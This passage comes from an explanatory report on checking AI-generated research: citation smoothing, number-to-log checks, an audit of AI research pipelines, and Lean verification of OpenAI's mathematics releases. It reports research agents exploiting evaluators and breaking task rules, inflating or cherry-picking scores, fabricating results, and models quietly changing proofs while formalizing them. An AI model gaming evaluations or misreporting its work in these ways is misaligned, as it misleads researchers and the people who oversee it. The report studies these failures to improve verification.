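3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
4. The pipeline places each piece of evidence under its aspect, so that findings on the same point appear side by side.
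5. A model judge scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim.

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing. They tested seven systems, including newer models than those in Onweller and colleagues' study, on four sets of questions. On the largest set, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol showed material smoothing, compared with just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

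Two people independently scored 73 of the claims, using the same instructions as the judge. They gave identical scores 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. But that person agreed with the judge on only 62% of the claims the judge scored 3 or more, so the shares of smoothed claims may be too high. The differences between systems are large enough that some are probably real.

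Part of the cause may be that agents rarely open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An agent that has seen only an extract can cite a relevant page with a working link and still get the details wrong. This may also help explain the low support rates Onweller and colleagues found in older models.

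To test this explanation, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited, with instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or with both. With both, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. Telling a pipeline's writer to be careful will therefore probably have limited effect unless the writer also has the text.

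Singha Roy and colleagues also summarise the findings of DeepTRACE, a method that audits research agents by splitting their answers into statements. The audited agents gave one-sided answers to debate questions and made many statements that their listed sources did not support. One-sidedness, like smoothing, is hard to detect by checking citations one at a time.

### Keeping, repairing or deleting a claim

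The simplest response to a failed check is to delete the reference, but this can damage the text. Liu and colleagues audited 20 papers produced by AutoResearchClaw and found a few empty spaces where the system had removed a reference without repairing the sentence. Such gaps are likely because the reference check is the last of the system's 23 stages, after review, revision and the final quality check. No later stage examines the claim that relied on a removed reference. If a pipeline checks references before revision, the writer can still find another source or withdraw the claim.

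The right repair depends on what failed. If the source is real and supports the claim but the reference has a wrong author or title, the pipeline should correct the reference and keep the claim. This would have been the right repair for some of KPMG's citations. If the source supports only a narrower claim, the writer should narrow the sentence. If a claim has no source and a new search doesn't find one, the pipeline should remove the claim and any conclusion that depends on it. It should then check any new wording, because each repair may introduce another error.

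Repairs seem to work better when the writer has the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their reports without further searching, then scored the results against criteria written by experts. Revising without added material raised the scores by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5. Revising with the evidence that SmoothScore had collected raised them by 4.4 and 12.0 points. This evidence helped at least as much as the full documents did, though it was only about a tenth to a fifth as long. The scores measure a report's general quality, not only its accuracy, and the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals. Even so, the comparison suggests that a checker should pass on the passages it found as well as its verdict.

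### Wrong sources and missing evidence

A report can cite a mistaken source faithfully, as in the invented example with the faulty sensors, and pass every step described here. One misleading document can be enough to produce false conclusions in a final report, according to Singha Roy and colleagues' summary of *Is Deep Research Reliable?*

Corrections and retractions can reveal some mistaken sources, but a pipeline has to look for them separately. Sadeghi and colleagues' system excludes correction notices when it fetches a paper's full text, which keeps it from mistaking a short notice for the paper itself. As a result, the judge does not receive the notice along with the text.

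For an important claim, a pipeline can also look for a second source, but agreement helps only if the sources are independent. The false reference in EY's report had already appeared on another website, and a checker that counted the report and the website as separate confirmations would have wrongly rated the reference as better supported.

Evidence that the search never found is even harder to handle. Onweller and colleagues' evaluators read only the pages a report cites, and even SmoothScore's agent looks for contrary evidence only in the cited documents. These checks will therefore miss any contradictory study that the original search missed. A pipeline can run a new search for evidence against its main conclusions, preferably with different search terms and databases. If that search finds nothing, the contrary evidence may not exist, or it may be in a paper that the databases don't cover.

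## How can a pipeline check numbers, code and experimental results?

When a pipeline reports its own results, such as a score of 26.26 for its method, the evidence is in its logs and code, not in outside sources. A checker can compare the number with the log, run the code again, and compare the description of the method with the program. Matching numbers to logs takes little work and catches invented figures, but it can miss a real score reported for the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of nine research agents, found that most unsupported numbers were of this kind.

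### Four types of claim

Meng and colleagues at Google published the Chain-of-Evidence standard in May 2026. They liken it to ACID, four properties that define a reliable database transaction without prescribing how to build the database. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides the standard into completeness (every claim has a recorded chain of evidence) and correctness (the chain supports the claim). A number whose tag points to the wrong log line satisfies only completeness.

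The standard covers four types of claim, but ScientistOne, the research system built to meet it, does not apply the full test to all of them.

| Type of claim | Invented example | Evidence the standard requires | What ScientistOne checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Earlier work reached 21.89." | A real work whose content fits the description | A model compares the claim with the work's abstract |
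| Numerical | "Our method scores 26.26." | A recorded output, such as a log entry | Software compares the number with the tagged entry |
| Methodological | "We use a three-layer network." | The code that implements the method | Software compares the wording with part of the experiment log |
| Conclusion | "Our method beats the baseline by 5%." | Valid reasoning from supported claims | A model looks for overclaims and contradictions |

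A log is a weak substitute for code when checking a paper's description of its method. One ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Language models had helped find that procedure, so the log may have contained similar wording. Meng and colleagues list checking conclusions as an open problem.

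### Checking claims before writing the prose

ScientistOne collects its literature notes, scores, logs and code before it starts to write. It also runs ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect. The writing process then has six steps:

1. Conceive: a model writes the outline and tags each claim with its evidence, which can include ablation results.
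2. Ground: software checks that each tagged item exists and that the main score matches the best run. Baseline figures must come from the literature notes or carry the label "estimated".
3. Critic: a model looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as unfair comparisons.
4. Resolve: a model rewrites the outline to fix the problems from steps 2 and 3. These three steps run for up to two rounds, and the system abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
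5. Compose: a model writes each section from the outline and tags the sentences again.
6. Verify: the system checks the finished draft against the tags, and a model rewrites or removes the claims that fail. A draft with a serious violation cannot become the final paper.

The system strips the tags from the final text, so a reader who wants to trace a number needs a separate provenance record.

In 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627, or 98.1%, to their log entries. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches. But the test accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, and it searches three lines either side of the tagged line, where another run's result could appear. On one of the benchmark's tasks, ScientistOne's result was only 1.3% better than the human expert's,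 so the test would accept either result in place of the other. The second step checks the main score separately, but secondary results depend on this looser test.

### A registry of recorded results

AutoResearchClaw keeps a list of every value its experiments produced, including the mean, standard deviation and individual runs for each condition. Liu and colleagues call this the verified registry. The experiment code reports its results through a program it cannot alter, and the writing model can read the registry but not change it. The system fills the tables directly from the registry and gives them to the writing model.

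After drafting, software extracts every number from the text and looks for it under the condition that the sentence describes. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole paper. In other sections, the software replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten topics with and without this gate, keeping the best of three attempts each time. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality. Three papers were accepted with the gate and five without it, but three of those five contained values that were not in any record. Ten topics are too few for a reliable rate, but the quality score evidently did not penalise invented numbers enough to keep those three papers below 5.

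The system also will not write a paper when its experiments yield no usable result. In a separate test, 11 of 13 failed runs stopped at the drafting stage because of problems such as missing software, datasets that would not load and designs too large for the time available.

### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also developed the CoE Integrity Audit, which examines finished papers together with their code. They applied it to ScientistOne, AutoResearchClaw and three other systems: AI Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist; DeepScientist, a single agent with separate coding and writing skills; and AI-Researcher, which has specialised agents for surveying, coding and writing. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers on each of five tasks.

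The tasks come from ADRS, a benchmark of problems in computer systems. In Prism, for example, the system must place language models on a group of processors, and in Cloudcast it must reduce the cost of sending data between clouds. A fixed program, the evaluator, scores each solution.

The audit has four checks. Score verification re-runs the submitted code and compares the result with the paper's main score. The specification check looks for code that breaks the task's rules or exploits the evaluator. The reference check looks up each cited work in scholarly databases but does not test whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. The method check compares the paper's description with the code. It allows simplification, but not a fundamentally different algorithm. For the specification and method checks, model judges read the code several times and the majority verdict counts.

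| System | Main score reproduced | Code broke the rules | References not found | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

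The first column covers 12 papers per system because the score for one task, EPLB, depends partly on hardware speed. People reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but only a sample of the verdicts on methods.

### How different can two scores be?

Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so an exact match would be too strict a test. Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and set the permitted relative difference at:

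tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |mean|)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If five runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.2, three standard deviations come to 0.6%, so the 1% minimum applies. If the standard deviation is 1, the tolerance rises to 3%. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so verdicts close to the limit are uncertain. One AutoResearchClaw paper narrowly failed because it reported 3,311 and the re-runs averaged 3,214, a gap of 3.0%.

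In a much clearer case, an AI Scientist-v2 paper on Prism reported a score of 25.39, but the code submitted with it scored 22.79. With the minimum tolerance of 1%, any figure from 22.56 to 23.02 would have passed. The reported figure was 11.4% too high and would have passed only if the standard deviation had been at least 0.87.

The auditors traced the score of 25.39 to an ablation in the system's records. AI Scientist-v2 had given its writing model summaries of all four stages of the search, and the model had reported the ablation's score as the result of the submitted code. A search for the number anywhere in the logs would have found it, because the ablation had produced that score.

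Meng and colleagues found four such papers and call the pattern cherry-picking. The term does not fit all four, because one Prism paper reported a score 4.7% lower than its code achieved, on a task where higher is better. Some of these errors may therefore come from confusion between runs. The auditors also give inconsistent accounts of how they obtained the submitted code. According to one appendix, they chose from the first two stages only. According to another, they took the highest-scoring code from all four stages, which would normally have been the version that scored 25.39. The paper and its code disagree in either case, but the adaptation may have contributed to the mismatch.

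The smaller discrepancies are better evidence of selective reporting. Of 13 papers whose main score differed from the re-run on the same metric and scale, nine were within 5%, and the differences favoured the paper. Random variation alone should produce differences in both directions. If a system reports its best run, a repeat will usually score worse, even if nothing was invented. A pipeline can reduce this problem by reporting the average and the number of runs, and by fixing in advance which run will supply the main result.

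### Why errors passed AutoResearchClaw's gate

The auditors almost certainly tested a version of AutoResearchClaw that included the registry, so a missing registry does not appear to explain its low scores. NewReleases' *github aiming-lab/AutoResearchClaw v0.3.2* lists the registry as a new feature. The auditors used version 0.4.0, and NewReleases' *github aiming-lab/AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0* lists the changes since 0.3.2. However, Meng and colleagues do not discuss the registry, and it is unclear whether it worked as intended on the adapted tasks.

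The auditors give three causes for the seven scores that failed to match. Five of the system's 15 submissions depended on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran the programs alone. AutoResearchClaw's copy of the Cloudcast evaluator included a change that was not in the official version. On the transaction-scheduling task, scores varied randomly by 2 to 3%. None of these causes involves an invented number. A registry confirms that a run produced the reported value, whereas the audit tests whether the submitted code produces it again elsewhere.

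A recorded number can also measure the wrong thing. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1. The system had presented an internal measure as the benchmark score and used the same measure to compare its method with a baseline. The paper was consistent throughout, and a registry that stores values without each metric's official name and range could easily accept the score.

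The mismatches between methods and code have a different cause. AutoResearchClaw writes its code in stages 10 to 13 and its paper in stages 16 to 23. According to Meng and colleagues, the writing model had information about the experiments but didn't see how the program worked. The paper that narrowly failed the score check described a fast approximation of each schedule's cost, but the code ran the full simulator every time. Giving the writing model the final code would be a simple improvement, and a checker should then compare the finished description with that same version of the code.

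### Weaknesses in the audit

Meng and colleagues graded their system, ScientistOne, against a standard they had designed it to meet. ScientistOne takes every reference from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases the audit searches, so its perfect result for references is largely due to its design. They also never tested ScientistOne without its verifier, so the audit does not show how much of the system's performance comes from the verifier rather than its other features.

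The other systems had to work on tasks they were not designed for. The auditors changed or created 16 source files for AI Scientist-v2 and changed 19 for AI-Researcher, while DeepScientist needed only new prompts. AutoResearchClaw plans programs with several files, but ADRS expects a single file, which explains the missing helper files.

The auditors' own changes affected AI Scientist-v2 most. They added a testing program to its starting code, and in ten runs the agent copied the pattern and used the official evaluator to tune its own solution, which the rules forbid. They later changed how they selected the submitted code but did not regenerate the papers, so a paper could describe a different program from the one they audited. They advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on rule-breaking or method descriptions.

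The majority vote also let violations through. In the LLM-SQL task, a program rearranges a table so that a language model can reuse more of the text it has already processed. A DeepScientist program ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then restored the original column names. The evaluator counted rows and characters but did not check that values remained in the correct columns. The program's score of 0.697 passed verification because the code did achieve it. Only two of the five judges flagged the program, one short of a majority.

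ScientistOne's code contained the same exploit in one run, and only one judge flagged it. The zeros for both systems in the table are therefore too low. AutoResearchClaw's zero is doubtful too, because the method check found code written to inflate a score in three of its papers. Requiring only one judge's vote would have flagged five more papers across these three systems. People were already reviewing every flagged paper, so checking five more would have added little work.

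This weakness could matter more as systems make more attempts at a task. When Meng and colleagues raised ScientistOne's budget on LLM-SQL from 100 evaluations to 200 and then 500, the share of solutions flagged for exploiting the metric rose from almost none to about 50% and then 70%. They ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Claims without numbers receive little checking. Meng and colleagues give "near-optimal" as an example of wording that ScientistOne's verifier does not fully catch. They used ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer from Google, to grade 75 papers from five systems out of 10. ScientistOne averaged 4.5, AI-Researcher 3.4, AI Scientist-v2 and DeepScientist 2.5 each, and AutoResearchClaw 1.9. ScholarPeer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with two for the next best system. But ScientistOne's three papers on EPLB scored 1, 3 and 8. Meng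 and colleagues attribute the rejections of ScientistOne's papers to exaggerated claims. ScholarPeer ran on the same model family that wrote the papers, so its scores are a weak measure of scientific quality. Meng and Pfister describe the system as an experimental prototype, not ready for production use.

### Other audits

There seems to be no independent replication of Google's audit. The closest comparison is *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, which used a coding agent to check 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. The agent reads the paper and code, looks for contradictions, and runs the experiments if reading does not settle whether a claim holds. The two projects share an author, Jiefeng Chen of Google, so they are not fully independent.

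The agent verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated. Chen and colleagues define fabrication as any conflict between paper and code, or between reported and actual results, so the term includes ordinary programming errors. In most of the fabricated cases (16.8% of all claims), the experiment differed from its description. In one paper, the program set the success rate to 0.85 and added random noise instead of measuring the rate. A registry would record that output as a genuine result. AutoResearchClaw scans code for fixed result values before running it, which might catch the simplest cases.

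Only 3.0% of claims had the right data and experiment but a wrong result. Of these, 85.9% contradicted a stored log or file, so comparing numbers with records should catch most of them. The same comparison would catch few of the faulty experiments, which are a much larger group.

Six AI researchers checked the 144 fabrications that the agent reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. Chen and colleagues also ran a different coding agent on the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of its 337 reports. The second agent was less precise but found almost twice as many real problems. Because the main audit used the first agent, the true rate of fabrication is probably well above 21.2%.

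The agent classified 0.4% of claims in papers by the FARS system as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers also contained at least one fabrication, and the agent could not verify 68.5% of their claims.

Time and computing budgets limit how much a checker can re-run. *FactReview* (2026) describes a review system that runs a paper's code. In its test on 300 papers, each checker had 60 minutes and 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per paper. An hour is enough to re-run many small programs but not an experiment that took days. A pipeline should label the results of such experiments as unchecked.

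### Linking each number to the right run

*Beyond fabrication* tested a checker that tries to match each reported number to the specific result its sentence describes, instead of accepting any number that appears somewhere in the agent's files. The simpler search accepted almost all of the unsupported numbers. The stricter checker was usually right when it certified a claim, but it failed to certify many claims that people could trace. Sentences with several numbers and large tables of similar results caused some of these failures. A pipeline should therefore send uncertified numbers for further checking instead of deleting them.

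The study also found little evidence that longer runs are less reliable. Across 135 submissions, integrity scores fell by an estimated 5.21 for each unit increase in the logarithm of hours, but by only 0.33 when comparing runs by the same agent. Differences between agents seem to explain most of the original pattern.

Matching is easier if the pipeline stores more than the value. The record for the Prism score of 25.39 could also include the metric, the ablation's run number and the code version. Software could then detect that the ablation ran on a different version from the one submitted, and block the sentence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) uses a similar ledger, which links every numerical claim to a specific place in a file. Software has confirmed that the entries match the stored results, but independent human sign-off is pending.

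### When the experiment does not answer the question

A correct number can come from a useless experiment. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of testing a model on a small dataset. All eight produced identical results of zero, so the results could not show which was best. The resulting paper still passed the numerical gate because the zeros were real measurements in the registry.

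Human review of the FARS papers found similar problems, although that system had the lowest fabrication rate in the audit by Chen and colleagues. *FARS* (2026) reports that reviewers compared the papers' claims with the code, logs and raw outputs, and recorded faults in experimental design 64 times and fabricated results 21 times. The fabrications suggest that the coding agent's rate of 0.4% is too low, although the two audits did not necessarily cover the same papers.

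Software can detect some design faults before anyone writes the paper. AutoResearchClaw had flagged the eight identical conditions and warned that the results did not vary, but neither warning stopped the run. A second run included scripted expert guidance to check that the methods produced different outcomes. It yielded usable comparisons, and its paper scored 8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4 for the first run's paper. Making the system stop at the existing warning would have ended the first run without a human reviewer, though someone would still have had to redesign the experiment.

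## What does a machine-checked proof verify, and what does it leave unchecked?

Mathematics allows a stricter check than re-running an experiment. A person or a model can translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. If the program accepts every step, the formal theorem almost certainly holds, no matter who or what wrote the proof. OpenAI began publishing Lean files with its AI-generated proofs in August 2026. Much of the criticism of its releases concerns matters that Lean can't check, such as whether a result is new and whether the paper contains the same proof as the Lean file.

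### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. A small program called the kernel checks, step by step, that the object follows from Lean's rules. Mathematicians rarely write this object by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps, and a large library of existing theorems. A language model can write the commands too. If the resulting proof contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not the model.

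A Lean file can compile without errors and still contain a gap. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with only a warning. An author can also declare any statement an axiom, so that it is assumed without proof. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, including the one that "sorry" adds. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others are worth questioning. Some proofs use compiled code for a long calculation, and a reader of those proofs must also trust the compiler.

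A complete formal proof can differ from the argument it is supposed to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that compiled, but it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not verify the original argument, which was still wrong.

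The table uses the same polynomial to show what could go wrong at each point.

| Question | What can answer it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow from the rules? | Lean's kernel | The proof uses the wrong factorisation, and the kernel rejects it. |
| Are there gaps or extra assumptions? | Lean's list of axioms | The file assumes the inequality as an axiom. |
| Does the formal statement match the claim? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject | The file proves the inequality only when x is at least 1. |
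| Does the written proof match the formal one? | A comparison of the two, step by step | The paper keeps the wrong factorisation, and the file uses the right one. |
| Is the result new? | A literature search and specialists in the field | A textbook already contains it. |
| Can people understand the proof? | Mathematicians who try to explain or reuse it | The file runs to hundreds of lines without explanation. |

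### Known results and early attempts

OpenAI first ran into trouble over novelty. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

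Lean could not have prevented this, because it accepts a correct proof whether or not the theorem is new. The papers GPT-5 had found were evidence that the problems were already solved, so asking Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake.

In February 2026, OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a process that relied on expert feedback. The company posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, it thought at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had at first considered its proof for problem 2 likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded it that the proof was wrong.

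Other entrants had similar trouble. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed their own solutions. Outside review worked quickly, but there were only ten problems and the organisers already knew the answers. OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, chosen the best of several attempts, so the results do not show what the model could do unaided.

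In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers as follow-up research. If those papers use the disproof's ideas, specialists have understood the argument well enough to build on it, which a Lean file cannot show.

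### Ten results with Lean files

The same document announced ten new results in August 2026, on subjects from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI said that claiming human authorship would be a misrepresentation, and it accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. This is a form of sign-off by the company, although the announcement does not name anyone who approved the proofs.

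The Lean files offered much better evidence of correctness than the expert opinions in February. But they were not fully independent of the written arguments, because one model wrote both. If the model misread a problem, the same misreading could appear in both, and the Lean file would still compile. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read each formal statement and its definitions. This takes far less time than checking the whole proof, since the written document alone is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

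The files also could not show who first had the ideas. The sphere-packing result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of many dimensions. According to Scientific American, its proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented it as the company's own. Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his work. A proof can be correct and its main result new even if it takes a central step from someone else without credit, so a novelty check has to cover the method as well as the theorem.

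Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Failures don't weaken a valid proof, but readers need to know about them to judge how often the model succeeds.

In its announcement, OpenAI also said it respected the signers of the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, whom it described as concerned about AI's impact. It agreed that a technology company could not settle the questions raised by AI systems that contribute to mathematical research.

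### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down within a finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that a flow can break down, and another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean.

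Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a chosen statement, but people have to decide whether that is the statement they wanted proved. A proof of any one of four official statements qualifies for the Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier-Stokes prize. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that OpenAI told a rival team it had proved breakdown in a fluid with an outside force acting on it. This version qualifies but does not settle every case. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as eligible only through a controversial loophole. Mediafax reports that the institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needs analysis and verification.

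The written proof is 166 pages long. Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He expects the proof to help the field after serious rewriting.

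The rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, used language models to obtain a related result and verified it in Lean in August. According to Tom's Hardware, Buckmaster called the proof "AI slop" and planned to rewrite it for clarity. Unreadable proofs are therefore not unique to OpenAI, and Lean does not discourage them, because a confusing proof compiles as well as a clear one.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures said OpenAI had announced the result without allowing time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

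### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the 166-page paper with the Lean files and found that the files sometimes prove different intermediate results by different methods. The files therefore do not check the paper's whole argument, although readers could reasonably have assumed they did.

One example comes from a lemma (a smaller result that supports the main theorem) about an equation whose input is a smooth, repeating function F. The lemma limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different limits:

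Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here N⁻¹F is the solution, and C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The subscript is the highest order of derivative included in the measure of size. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it requires more of F for the same kind of conclusion.

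Both proofs treat F as a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Solving the equation can multiply a wave's size by up to about 1 + |k|, which uses up one of the paper's four extra derivatives. The other three leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite. The Lean proof instead sums terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative. The paper's calculation looks sound, but the Lean theorem does not verify it.

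The second example is a limit on a term involving pressure. The paper derives it from a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operator, which may have been easier to formalize, and reaches a different limit that includes a quantity missing from the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two limits hard to compare.

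A model's Lean proof is likely to differ from the written proof because of how models formalize proofs. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the code compiles, with no penalty for departing from the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it, because a faithful translation would not compile.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI also said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, since many theorems have more than one proof. If so, Lean has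 checked only one of the two proofs, and the paper contains the other.

The study examines only two mismatches in detail, so it does not show how much of the paper has a matching formal proof. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, but their prompts stated their suspicions, so its agreement adds little to their own reading of the code. After a preliminary look, they predict that OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, a related model of fluids, has similar problems.

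They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve for every program. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean file. A pipeline could make that comparison easier with a provenance record that links each lemma in the paper to a Lean theorem. A checker could then compare each pair before release, and the writer could change the paper's lemma wherever the Lean version is weaker.

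Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone would still have to check the translation.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formalization might contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification. This is compatible with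 the 42% figure if OpenAI counted some checks other than Lean as full verification.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and fixing an outdated citation.

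Accounts differ on who found the problems. According to Fakti, OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be partly right if outsiders reported an error that OpenAI was already investigating. If an internal audit found the error within a day, OpenAI could probably have caught it before release with a short delay.

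Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But a model formalizing the manuscript might notice the error and correct it only in the code, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial. The Lean file would then compile, and the published paper would keep the mistake. To prevent this, the model would have to report every change it made to the written argument, and someone would have to make the same changes in the paper.

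The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this includes only problems found within about a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

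Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. According to Infobae, he considered only seven relevant and found just one with a Lean verification. That share is well below the reported average of 42%, so coverage may differ between fields. Most of the 30 may still be correct, but that matters less if specialists have no use for the results.

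Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he had looked at cited other mathematicians better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

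A Lean file also doesn't show how a model found a proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to Infobae. OpenAI released statistics on the number of attempts, but the failed problems would show which kinds of mathematics the model can't yet do.

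### Publish first or verify first?

OpenAI set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence on 21 September, after criticism of its Navier–Stokes announcement. Its members include Martin Hairer, one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, who had signed a statement criticising AI companies. The group advises on how to review and release results, but OpenAI said the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal work, NPR reports.

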